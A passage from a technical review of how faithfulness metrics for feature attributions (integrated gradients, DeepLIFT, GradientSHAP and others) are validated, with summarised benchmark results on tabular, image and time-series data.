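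Researchers have borrowed two terms from psychologists, who have a similar problem with tests of ability. A metric is valid if it measures what it should, which here is faithfulness, and reliable if it gives consistent results. Nobody can check validity directly without correct attributions to compare against. Reliability is easier to check, but as *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) points out, it is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a bathroom scale that always shows 70 kilograms is reliable but not valid.

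### Telling real attributions from random ones

Chan and colleagues measured how often a metric scores a real attribution better than random numbers, and called this diagnosticity. For each comparison, they picked a text, computed an attribution with a randomly chosen method, gave each word a random number between 0 and 1, and scored both lists with the metric. They made 8,000 comparisons for each combination of three datasets (two of film reviews and one of news articles) and two classifiers (BERT and a small convolutional network). The real attributions came from LIME, gradients, IG and removing single words.

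The table gives averages over the three datasets. The last column is the average number of times the program runs the classifier on altered texts to score one attribution.

| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation with the effects of single removals | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
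| Share of words removed before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Comprehensiveness had the highest average for both classifiers, but its lead over monotonicity is less clear than the averages suggest, because each ranked first in three of the six combinations of dataset and classifier. The stronger argument for comprehensiveness is that it needs only five runs however long the text is, while monotonicity needs one per word, or 193 on average for the longer film reviews.

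Without ties, guessing would give 50%. The very low figures in the last row come from ties, which count as failures. Removing one word rarely changes the predicted class, so the real and random attributions usually get the same score.

This experiment uses yet another formula called monotonicity. Chan and colleagues credit it to Arya and colleagues, but they compute a correlation, while the AIX360 check by Arya and colleagues returns only true or false. The program removes words from the most to the least important and correlates each word's attribution with the output just before that word is removed. Attributions and outputs both tend to fall in this order, so high scores are easy to get. On the example network, IG scores 0.99 and gradient times input scores 1.00, but the attribution that wrongly swaps x3 and x4 still scores 0.92. The figures of 73% and 75% are evidence for this formula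 only.

The check assumes that a real attribution is nearly always more faithful than a random one. Chan and colleagues prove that if this fails for a share ε of the pairs, the measured diagnosticity is off by at most ε. They presume that ε is small but don't measure it. The leading metrics are only a few percentage points apart, so an ε of 5% could reverse their order. Gradients and IG did worse than a random ranking in the ROAR experiments, so a small ε isn't a safe assumption. Another reason to doubt that ε is small is that one of the six kinds of attribution Chan and colleagues used averages the gradient over all the components of a word's embedding, where positive and negative slopes can cancel.

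Telling an attribution method from random numbers is also an easy test, so a metric with a diagnosticity of 100% could still put two good methods in the wrong order.

### Consistency across images and between metrics

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) ranked the attribution methods separately for each image and measured how far the rankings agreed. They used 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10 and one network with 86% accuracy. The methods were gradients, gradient times input, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance backwards through the network. As a control, they added edge detection, which traces the outlines in a picture and ignores the network.

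Their measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 if every image ranks the attribution methods in the same order and 0 if the rankings are random. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest score was 0.48, for comprehensiveness after the removal of 100 pixels, and it dropped to 0.37 without the edge detector. The score for the correlation between attributions and the effects of single pixels never got above 0.18.

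An alpha of 0.48 is better than it sounds for comparing averages. Suppose there are only two methods, and one wins on a share p of the images. The rankings from two images then differ with probability 2p(1 − p), compared with 1/2 by chance, so α = (2p − 1)². An alpha of 0.48 corresponds to winning on 85% of the images, and 0.65 to winning on 90%. Over thousands of images, either lead would be clear. Low agreement is a much bigger problem for someone deciding whether to trust the explanation of a single image. The check also assumes that one ranking should hold for every image, although a method may really be more faithful on some images than on others.

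Agreement between metrics was worse. When the program removed the highest-ranked pixels first, gradient times input came first with the mean colour as the replacement, and DeepSHAP came first with random colours. When it removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, where a small fall in the output is better, edge detection (which does not use the network) and deep Taylor decomposition led, and gradient times input came last. Tomsett and colleagues explain that edge detection gives low ranks to large areas of plain colour, and that replacing these areas with the mean colour removes little information. Many predictions were also so confident that removing pixels with negative attributions could hardly raise them.

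Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the metrics' scores across images. The correlation between comprehensiveness and the single-pixel correlation metric ranged from 0.00 for DeepSHAP to 0.34 for gradients. Even two versions of comprehensiveness that differed only in the replacement colour correlated at 0.57 to 0.77. For DeepSHAP, the score for removing the highest-ranked pixels first correlated at 0.77 with the score for removing the lowest-ranked first. This is a sign of disagreement, because high values are good for one score and bad for the other. A likely cause is that the network's output for some images falls a long way whichever pixels are removed first.

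Disagreement between metrics is a fault only if they are supposed to measure the same thing. Shanklin and colleagues proved that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can conflict even when the program computes both correctly.

The results of these checks may not carry over to other settings. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, March 2026) reports similar checks on eight metrics for attributions that explain a model's uncertainty instead of its prediction. Most of the metrics ranked the methods consistently across inputs, unlike those in the CIFAR-10 experiment, but agreement between methods was again low. Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration for one model and advise users to repeat the checks on their own models.

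### Reacting to deliberate disturbance

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, built a program called MetaQuantus that disturbs the input or the network and watches what happens to a metric's scores. A small disturbance adds noise of at most 0.001 to each pixel, or multiplies each weight by a random factor very close to 1, and must leave the predicted class unchanged. A large one adds noise of up to 1, or uses factors that vary widely, and must change the predicted class. The program computes four numbers between 0 and 1:

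- Similar scores: the average p-value of a statistical test that compares the scores before and after a small disturbance.
- Changed scores: one minus that p-value for a large disturbance.
- Same ranks: the share of attribution methods' ranks that survive a small disturbance.
- Worse scores: the share of cases in which a large disturbance makes the score worse.

The final score is the average of the four scores. The table shows results for ImageNet, averaged over disturbances of the input and the network. The last two rows give the expected values for two useless metrics, one that returns random numbers and one that always returns the same number.

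| Metric | Similar scores | Changed scores | Same ranks | Worse scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Random numbers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Always the same number | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Faithfulness Correlation works much like Sensitivity-n at a single n. Here it did hardly better than random numbers and slightly worse than a constant, while pixel flipping did clearly better. Using a larger number of feature subsets might make Faithfulness Correlation more stable, because each score depends on which subsets the program randomly draws.

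Max-sensitivity has a respectable average but did very poorly in one of the two tests, where a large disturbance made the score worse in only 2% of cases. The attributions nearly always looked at least as stable as before, which fits the earlier point that stability isn't evidence of faithfulness. The four separate numbers are more useful than their average because they show weaknesses like this one. Even a good metric is unlikely to reach 1, since p-values average about 0.5 when the scores differ only by random jitter.

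MetaQuantus assumes that a faithfulness score should get worse when the network is damaged. This is open to question, because an attribution method can explain a damaged network faithfully. Swapping the weights of x3 and x4 in the example network would also swap their IG attributions, and IG's comprehensiveness would rightly stay at 0.525. Hedström and colleagues themselves warn that a reliable metric may still be invalid, and that users could read too much into the results.

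### Recovering a known answer

A more direct test of validity uses a model simple enough that its correct explanation is known. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no tests on single pixels. They gave attributions only to the pixels the tree tested for a given image, and weighted those attributions by impurity, a measure of how mixed the training examples are at each test.

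Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained one decision tree on 50,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses on a black background, and another on similar images with textured backgrounds. They used 2,000 further images of each kind to check four metrics from the Quantus library: a version of pixel flipping that removes whole regions, Faithfulness Correlation, a correlation over single removals, and infidelity. None gave the value expected for a perfect explanation, and the closest was 30% off. They conclude that current metrics aren't reliable enough for real use.

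This conclusion assumes that the attributions taken from the tree are correct. But impurity describes the training data as a whole, so it needn't match a pixel's effect on the output for one image. A tested pixel may have no effect if both answers to the test lead to the same output. The conclusion also assumes that a perfect attribution should get a perfect score, but Edin and colleagues showed with linear models that even exact attributions can score below 1 on comprehensiveness. A gap of 30% could therefore come from the metric, the attributions or the expected value.

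The black background is also a problem because replacing a background pixel with black changes nothing, even if the tree tests that pixel. The textured backgrounds avoid this but make the altered images less like the images the tree was trained on. The study also left out Sensitivity-n on the grounds that it gives only a pass or a fail, although Ancona and colleagues had measured it as a correlation.

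Researchers can also plant a known clue in the training data, but the clue's shape can determine which method scores best. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, planted square watermarks in one copy of a photo dataset and horizontal stripes in another. They also designed two attribution methods, one to favour squares and the other full-width bands. Each method found more than 90% of the clue on the dataset that suited it and 60% or less on the other. On a removal test, the method that favoured squares did best on the watermarked images, particularly when much of each image was removed, and worst on the original photographs.

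Li and colleagues also used a planted clue to test retraining. They blanked out the centre of every image, which held the object, and in a second version they also blanked out a small area at the edge whose position depended on the class. A network retrained on the first version reached about 60% accuracy, but one retrained on the second reached 88% because it had learned to identify the class from the position of the gap at the edge. A retraining score can therefore make a removal appear to have taken away little information when it actually added some.

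### A limit on complete attributions

These checks all concern the metrics, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on the attributions themselves. People often take a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero attribution to mean that the feature doesn't matter. The following functions of a single feature t, with reference t = 0 and input t = 1, show why neither conclusion is reliable.

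| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution of t | Near t = 1, the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 1 | 1 | rises |
| min(1.5t, 2 − t) | 0 | 1 | 1 | falls |
| min(2t, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | stays flat |
| max(−2t, 2t − 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | rises |

With only one feature, completeness determines the attribution, so IG, Shapley values and any other complete method give these same numbers. The attribution depends only on the outputs at the input and the baseline, so it contains no information about how the function behaves near the input.

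The theorem extends this to models with many features, under three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear means that if a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
- The feature can take any value in an interval around its current one, and at least some of the reference inputs lie outside the part of that interval in question.
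- The possible models include ones that behave in any given way close to the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition.

IG and SHAP are both complete and linear. The paper's definition of IG allows random reference inputs, so it also covers the average that GradientSHAP approaches when it adds no noise.

Now suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between two descriptions of how the output responds to the feature, such as "rises" and "falls". Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models that fit the first description, and sensitivity the lowest probability over all models that fit the second. This is the statistical meaning of sensitivity, unrelated to the metrics of that name. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

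specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin also gives a sum of 1. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution, as in the table. It applies to questions such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chance of a loan, or whether a small change to a watermark would affect a diagnosis.

Attribution methods might work better on trained networks than on the worst possible model, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and IG performed close to chance in nearly all the tests. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, because the questions concerned small changes. On images, every method performed close to chance.

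IG can still get a high comprehensiveness score, but the theorem limits what conclusions that score can support. Setting t to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 for each of the first three functions in the table, so all three get a comprehensiveness of 1. IG, tested by removal, can be used to study what removing a feature would do, but studying the effect of a small change requires a method and a metric based on small changes.

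For a question about one or two features, running the model directly can be better than any attribution. Suppose the slope never exceeds L, and someone wants to detect a change in the output of at least ε when the feature moves by up to δ. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random trials succeed with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials are enough for 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features.

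IG satisfies both completeness and linearity, and the theorem shows that a conclusion people draw from its numbers fails. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem more broadly, as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit that applies even to very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also has a positive result for attributions to groups of features, consistent with the gain from treating x1 and x2 as a pair.

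### How free settings can decide the winner

Most removal tests let the user choose several settings. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) searched for settings that would favour a chosen method. They allowed three sizes for the block of pixels removed at each step, three replacements (two kinds of noise and a blur), and attributions with or without normalisation, giving 18 combinations, all drawn from common practice. They compared gradients, KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through the network.

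On handwritten digits, changing only the replacement changed the winner. The scores are areas under the deletion curve, so lower is better.

| Replacement | LRP | Gradients | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 25.19 | 20.23 | 23.94 |
| Blur | 19.31 | 22.96 | 24.87 |

On a set of small chest X-rays, each of the three methods ranked first under some settings, although some margins were as narrow as 19.55 against 19.95. On ImageNet and on pictures of clothing, gradients ranked first in every setting the paper lists.

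The researchers also improved the scores of individual methods, for example from 25.20 to 7.86 for LRP on digits. Some of this improvement is probably because the area appears to be a sum over steps, so larger blocks mean fewer steps and a smaller total. This doesn't explain the changes in which method scored best, because the methods in each comparison shared the same settings.

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every allowed combination and averaging the ranks. Gradients had the worst average rank on ImageNet even though they had won in every listed setting, so they must have done badly in many of the others. Averaging makes it harder to pick a convenient setting, but it takes 18 times the computation and ignores how large each win is. Someone still has to choose the allowed settings, and adding several near-copies of one that favours a method would improve that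 method's average rank.

### A protocol for comparisons

The following steps deal with the problems above:

1. Write down the question, the metric's formula and all settings before computing any scores. If a setting needs tuning, tune it on separate inputs.
2. Include a random ranking, plain gradients and gradient times input. For images, add an edge detector.
3. Score every method on the same inputs, and report the average difference between methods with an interval.
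4. Repeat the comparison with at least one other replacement value and a few cut-offs.
5. Report every result, including those that contradict the main one.

The controls show how much a method's extra computation improves its score. If integrated gradients with 50 steps scores no better than gradient times input, the score doesn't justify the extra steps. If an edge detector scores well, the metric is giving high scores to maps that only trace outlines in the image.

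Step 3 matters because some inputs give high scores to every method and others give low scores to all. Subtracting the two scores for each input removes this shared variation. If the differences have mean d and standard deviation s over n inputs, an approximate 95% interval is

d ± 1.96 · s/√n

Suppose two methods are scored on the same 100 inputs, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9, and their means differ by 0.03. If the analyst ignores the pairing, the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.03 to 0.09, so either method could be better. With pairing, the standard deviation of the differences, s, is 0.09, and the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.05. When the scores are skewed, the bootstrap is safer. It draws many new samples from the same inputs and recalculates the mean each time. Tomsett and colleagues used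 10,000 such samples.

Comparisons of many methods need wider intervals. Ten methods form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two of the 95% intervals would still exclude zero by chance. An interval computed over inputs also describes only one trained network. The proof in *The Attribution Impossibility* uses the fact that equally accurate models can rank the features differently. A claim about a method in general therefore needs tests on several networks, as in the experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues.

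When scores disagree, the comparison is most useful if it explains why. On the example network, the redundant pair causes IG to beat gradient times input on comprehensiveness but lose on the rank correlation. A reader who knows this can decide which result matters for the task. Sarpong and Commey also ask authors to state the assumptions behind the attributions themselves: how the method represents a missing feature, which reference it uses, which path it follows, how it alters inputs, and what quantity it passes back through the network.

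### Names and formulas in software

A report should give the metric's name, its formula and the software version. The table lists what five libraries compute.

| Library | Name of the metric | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Captum | Sensitivity (max) | Max-sensitivity, estimated from random points near the input |
| Captum | Infidelity | Mean squared error between predicted and actual changes in the output |
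| Quantus | Pixel flipping | Output as the highest-ranked pixels go first, usually summarised as an area; corresponds to comprehensiveness |
| Quantus | Monotonicity | True or false: whether the output never falls as features return |
| Quantus | Monotonicity correlation | Rank correlation between absolute attributions and estimated effects |
| Quantus | Max-sensitivity | Largest change in the attribution among random points near the input |
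| AIX360 | Monotonicity | True or false, as in Quantus |
| AIX360 | Faithfulness | Correlation between attributions and the output after single removals, with the sign reversed |
| BEExAI | Comprehensiveness | Change in the output at one cut-off, given as 30% of the features |
| BEExAI | Monotonicity | Share of neighbouring features whose effects shrink down the ranking, after averaging over inputs |
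| xai_evals | Monotonicity | As printed, the share of neighbouring attributions with the same sign |
| xai_evals | Sensitivity | Mean absolute change in the attributions after adding a little noise |

A quick way to find out which formula a new installation uses is to run it on the example network, where every score can be checked by hand.

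## What comparisons on tables, images and time series found

Few published comparisons include IG, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP together, and "SHAP" in results tables often means a method other than GradientSHAP. The comparisons below date from 2020 to 2025. Only one includes GradientSHAP by name, while two include expected gradients, which is GradientSHAP without the added noise.

### Fifty tabular datasets

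Sithakoul and colleagues ran BEExAI, their library for tabular data, on about 50 public datasets. For each dataset they trained a network with three layers of 128 units, explained 1,000 test rows, and repeated the procedure with five random seeds. The metrics replaced removed features with 0, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency used a single cut-off of 30% of the features. The comparison includes IG and DeepLIFT but not GradientSHAP. Its "SHAP" is Shapley value sampling, which estimates Shapley values from randomly sampled orderings of the features.

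The paper gives a full set of scores for one network, which predicts diamond prices from nine features. The prices run from 0 to 1, and the network explains 97.9% of their variation.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Monotonicity (higher is better) | Max-sensitivity × 100 (lower is more stable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.086 | 0.098 | 0.975 | 0.073 |
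| IG | 0.105 | 0.068 | 0.825 | 0.068 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.110 | 0.068 | 0.825 | 0.068 |
| LIME | 0.101 | 0.078 | 0.700 | 0.076 |
| Plain gradients | 0.077 | 0.110 | 0.875 | 0.033 |

Removing IG's top features moved the predicted price by about a tenth of its range, compared with a twelfth for DeepLIFT. IG's lead on this measure, comprehensiveness, is about four times the standard deviation between seeds, so it is unlikely to come from random variation in training.

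DeepLIFT's lead on monotonicity is weaker evidence. Each seed allows only eight comparisons, and a mean of 0.975 with the reported spread implies that DeepLIFT got all eight right on four seeds and seven on the fifth. IG got seven right on three seeds and six on two. The lead is therefore one or two comparisons per network. The monotonicity ranking also nearly reverses the comprehensiveness ranking. Of the six methods, DeepLIFT and plain gradients had the two highest monotonicity scores and the two lowest comprehensiveness scores.

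Plain gradients were the most stable method but had the worst comprehensiveness and sufficiency, as one would expect if stability is a poor measure of faithfulness. The max-sensitivity values look too small. The paper sets the radius to the average distance between data points, which is large enough to turn one diamond into a quite different one. Attributions should then change a great deal, but the reported changes are below 0.001, so the program may have used a much smaller radius.

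Shapley value sampling came first on more than 59% of the datasets for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and two related scores. No other method came first on more than 12%. On monotonicity, first places were split almost evenly between Shapley value sampling (33%), DeepLIFT (32%) and LIME (28%). Counting first places exaggerates small differences. For example, IG was only 0.005 behind the top method on comprehensiveness for the diamonds dataset, but the count would ignore how close it was. Removal tests also suit Shapley value sampling because it works by replacing features.

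### Networks with built-in answers

Lee and colleagues mostly compared methods without removal tests. They wrote small networks by hand, each with one known behaviour, and measured the squared error between each attribution and the expected answer. They also trained ordinary networks, with three hidden layers of 100 units, to imitate the same behaviours. Each test used 1,000 inputs and five random initialisations. The comparison included IG and DeepLIFT but again not GradientSHAP.

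The table gives the errors on the trained networks, where lower is better.

| Behaviour | IG | DeepLIFT | Gradient times input | Shapley value sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Features that cancel | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.108 | 0.068 |
| Features that interact | 0.084 | 0.089 | 0.124 | 0.074 |
| Zeros that carry information | 0.345 | 0.351 | 0.953 | 0.218 |
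| Logical AND | 0.044 | 0.045 | 0.066 | 0.045 |
| Logical OR | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The scores for IG and DeepLIFT never differ by more than 0.006, which is well within the variation between initialisations. This agreement was not guaranteed, because the networks had three layers of nonlinear units and the two methods must agree only when there is one. The result supports using DeepLIFT as a faster substitute for IG on small ReLU networks. Both methods also clearly outperform gradient times input on most of the tests.

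On the handwritten networks, IG and DeepLIFT matched the expected answers exactly for every behaviour in the table except cancelling features, where both had an error of 0.175. In that test, one feature can switch off the effect of another. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient whose temperature is normal only because they recently took a fever-reducing drug.

A single unit can reproduce the failure. Let the output be max(0, x − 10c), with x = 2, c = 1 and a reference of (0, 0). Since x − 10c is negative everywhere between the reference and the actual input, every slope along that line is 0, and IG gives 0 to both features. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule does the same because the unit's output never changes. The Shapley values are 1 for x and −1 for c, which show that the two features work against each other. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule also gives 1 and −1, but Captum, the library used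 for these tests, doesn't include it.

The error on cancelling features fell to about 0.06 on the trained networks. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the conflict over many units, so fewer are completely inactive. If so, results from the handwritten version overstate the errors that IG and DeepLIFT make on cancelling features in practice.

Lee and colleagues also measured max-sensitivity on networks whose slopes change abruptly. On the trained versions, Shapley value sampling scored 1.0, DeepLIFT 17.5, IG 17.9 and gradient times input 96.6. DeepLIFT and IG nearly tied again, and averaging slopes over a distance, as IG does, made attributions much steadier than using the slope at one point, as gradient times input does. The only large gap between IG and DeepLIFT in these comparisons came from Captum's misplaced normalisation step.

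The expected answers, which Lee and colleagues derived by setting features to a reference value, are partly a matter of convention. A logical OR raises the same problem as the redundant pair in the example network, so an error of zero for an OR means only that a method shares the credit as the benchmark does.

### A comparison that includes GradientSHAP

*Feature Importance for Deep Neural Networks* (Fluri, 2024) compared all three methods on artificial data. The target was a noisy weighted sum of up to 20 relevant features, with whole-number weights between −10 and 10, squeezed into the range 0 to 1. Some datasets also had ten spurious features, which had no weight but could be correlated with the relevant ones, or five irrelevant features, independent of everything else. The network was tiny, with hidden layers of 5, 4 and 2 units. Fluri generated 1,000 rows and trained a new network 100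 times for each kind of data. The reference value for each feature was its mean, 1.

The scores show what share of the variation in the true weights the attributions explained.

| Data | IG | GradientSHAP | DeepLIFT | Shapley value sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak correlation | 0.186 | 0.183 | 0.236 | 0.223 |
| Strong correlation | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.174 | 0.146 |
| Weak, with spurious features | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.183 | 0.174 |
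| Strong, with spurious features | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.137 |
| Weak, with spurious and irrelevant features | 0.141 | 0.139 | 0.154 | 0.179 |

IG and GradientSHAP are practically equal throughout. This fits the use of a single reference, since summing the attributions of 200 test rows removes most of GradientSHAP's sampling error. DeepLIFT leads IG in every row of the table, by about three standard errors in the first two rows but less than one in the last, with 100 repetitions.

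All the scores are low, perhaps partly because of how Fluri summarises the attributions. For each feature, the printed formula divides the sum of its attributions over all rows by the sum of their absolute values. In a linear model, the size of the feature's weight cancels out. Making the weight ten times larger would change contributions of 2, 2 and −1 to 20, 20 and −10, but the result would still be 3/5. Using the mean as the reference also makes the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel in the sum. Even exact attributions could therefore score poorly.

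A second problem is that the known answers describe the data, not the network. The networks explained 42% to 61% of the variation in the test data, although a model of the correct form could explain about 86%. If two features are strongly correlated, a network can also rely on either one. An attribution that is faithful to such a network will not recover the true weights, which may be why every method's score fell when the correlation was strong. The handwritten networks of Lee and colleagues don't have this problem.

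Fluri found the largest differences between methods in max-sensitivity, summed over the test rows. On weakly correlated data with only relevant features, the total was 2.8 for IG, 7.5 for DeepLIFT and 21,809 for GradientSHAP. In the same order, the totals were 27, 64 and 656 on California house prices, and 11, 17 and 309 on Ames house prices.

Fluri explains GradientSHAP's instability by grouping it with methods that work by altering the input. GradientSHAP's random sampling is a more likely cause, since IG also averages gradients and was the most stable method in these tests. Max-sensitivity counts random differences between two runs as instability. The standard deviation between repetitions, 41,842, was almost twice the mean, which suggests a few extreme cases dominate the total. Using the same random draws for the original and altered inputs would separate sampling noise from any real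 sensitivity to the input.

The three methods had nearly the same infidelity scores on real data. On the California data, the scores were 0.093 for IG, 0.092 for GradientSHAP and 0.091 for DeepLIFT, with standard deviations above 0.05. Fluri altered each feature with noise that had a standard deviation of only 0.03. Such small changes suit local attributions, but these three methods produce global ones.

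### Data recorded over time

One of Fluri's datasets contains daily values of five factors that economists use to explain share returns. IG again had a lower max-sensitivity (24) than DeepLIFT (34) and GradientSHAP (312). LIME scored best of all, at 0.9. But the network explained only 13% of the variation in the test data, so there was little behaviour to explain. LIME can assign exactly zero to features with weak effects, and an attribution full of zeros is very stable.

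Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, studied alerts from a system that monitors a university network in Tallinn for attacks. They trained an LSTM to separate important alerts from irrelevant ones, and it classified 3,985 of 4,000 test cases correctly. They then scored four attribution methods on 2,000 cases.

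| Method | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Monotonicity (higher is better) | Max-sensitivity (lower is more stable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.756 | 78.35% | 0.0008 |
| IG | 0.176 | 73.70% | 0.1774 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.396 | 64.45% | 0.0245 |
| LIME | 0.421 | 59.55% | 0.3617 |

Faithfulness correlation resembles Sensitivity-n at a single n. The monotonicity figures all correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 2,000, such as 1,567 for DeepLIFT. This suggests that each case was scored pass or fail, as in AIX360, although that doesn't match the printed formula.

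The p-values for DeepLIFT's lead over IG are far below one in a million, but they only show that the difference holds across alerts for this one trained network. The scores also may not measure DeepLIFT as its inventors defined it. Kalakoti and colleagues used Captum, which can't apply DeepLIFT's rules inside PyTorch's built-in LSTMs. If their network used that standard component, Captum used ordinary gradients there, and the result is closer to gradient times input.

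This could also explain the tiny max-sensitivity. The network's output probabilities are close to 0 or 1 for most alerts, so their slopes are close to zero. The printed formula doesn't scale attributions to a common length, so a method that returns very small numbers will look very stable.

The DeepSHAP result also calls for caution, because its faithfulness correlation was only about half that of DeepLIFT, the method it builds on. Since the two methods are closely related, the gap suggests differences in the reference inputs or the software. DeepSHAP came from a different library, and the paper doesn't state which reference inputs it used.

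Kalakoti and colleagues also asked security analysts to name the five features that matter most. On average, DeepLIFT's top five included 68% of those features and IG's included 34%, which is a measure of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Neither study tests attributions for individual moments in a series. Kalakoti and colleagues removed the time of each alert before training, so each input was in effect a row of a table. A removal test on real sequences would need to remove the moments that raised the output separately from those that lowered it, because their effects can cancel each other out.

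### How the reference changes results on images

*GANMEX* provides the clearest evidence that settings can matter more than the choice of method. Its 2020 experiments on small networks tested IG and DeepLIFT with three references each. The attributions explain why a network chose one class over a specified second class, for example why it classified a digit as a 0 and not a 6. The references were a black image, the most similar training image from the second class, and an image from the second class that a generative network made to resemble the input. Expected gradients drew its references at random from the second class.

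The test changed the highest-ranked pixels first, turning each value x into 1 − x, so black became white. The table gives the average fall in the difference between the two classes' scores over the first 100 changes. Higher values are better, and they can exceed 1 because the second class's score can rise above the first's.

| Method and reference | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black | 0.614 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
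| IG, similar training image | 1.249 | 0.861 | 0.485 |
| IG, generated image | 1.421 | 0.921 | 0.494 |
| Expected gradients | 1.260 | 0.878 | 0.516 |
| DeepLIFT, black | 0.505 | 0.377 | 0.323 |
| DeepLIFT, similar training image | 0.639 | 0.634 | 0.464 |
| DeepLIFT, generated image | 0.724 | 0.621 | 0.451 |

On MNIST, integrated gradients (IG) scored 0.614 with a black reference and 1.249 with a reference from the second class. Expected gradients scored 1.260, about twice as high as IG with the black reference, but nearly all of that advantage came from the choice of reference.

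The black reference does so badly because of how the test works. To turn a 0 into a 6, some black pixels must become white, and a method scores higher for finding them. With a black reference, IG gives those pixels zero attribution. A reference that shows a 6 differs from the input at exactly those pixels. The better references therefore suit both the question and this way of altering pixels, and the results don't show that they would still score better if the test replaced pixels with grey.

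IG and DeepLIFT still differ clearly on two of the datasets when both use the same training image as the reference. IG scores 1.249 on MNIST against 0.639 for DeepLIFT, and 0.861 against 0.634 on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, the gap is only 0.021. But with a black reference, DeepLIFT is slightly ahead on both SVHN and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, *GANMEX* also used a retraining test like ROAR, in which IG and DeepLIFT scored 0.295 and 0.294 with the similar training image, while expected gradients scored 0.211. The near tie between IG and DeepLIFT doesn't contradict IG's lead on the original network, because the retraining test scores a new network.

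The results also depend on how many pixels are changed. When the test continued until every pixel had changed, expected gradients dropped to 0.626 on SVHN, behind both IG (0.844) and DeepLIFT (0.750) with the similar training image. The later steps of this test are hard to interpret because an inverted house number is still the same number, so the network's original answer returns towards the end.

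Expected gradients scored higher than IG and DeepLIFT on rank-correlation monotonicity on all three datasets. On MNIST it scored 0.357, compared with 0.118 to 0.264 for IG and 0.087 to 0.206 for DeepLIFT, depending on the reference. All three methods scored below 0.06 on CIFAR-10, where single pixels have little effect. Removing one pixel at a time scored highest there, as expected, because the metric is based on single pixels.

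*GANMEX* also reports computing times. For 10,000 MNIST images, DeepLIFT took 0.6 seconds, IG with 200 steps 43.5 seconds and expected gradients 64.1 seconds. The generated references required another five hours of training for MNIST and almost 24 hours for CIFAR-10.

Zhuo and Ge (2024) report in *IG²* that there is still no consensus on which reference is best. They list several in use, including black images, black and white images used together, training images, blurred copies, random noise and the most distant possible image. Their own method creates a reference by changing the input step by step until the network's internal representation of it resembles that of an image from another class. This reference depends on both the input and the network, as do the generated images in *GANMEX*. Two papers that report "IG" may therefore use the same formula but test very different attributions.

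### Broader image benchmarks

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) tested 14 methods, including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and expected gradients. The tests used 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets, which ranged from handwritten digits to large photographs. On the simplest images, most methods beat random attributions on nearly every metric. On SVHN, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and expected gradients beat random attributions on all metrics.

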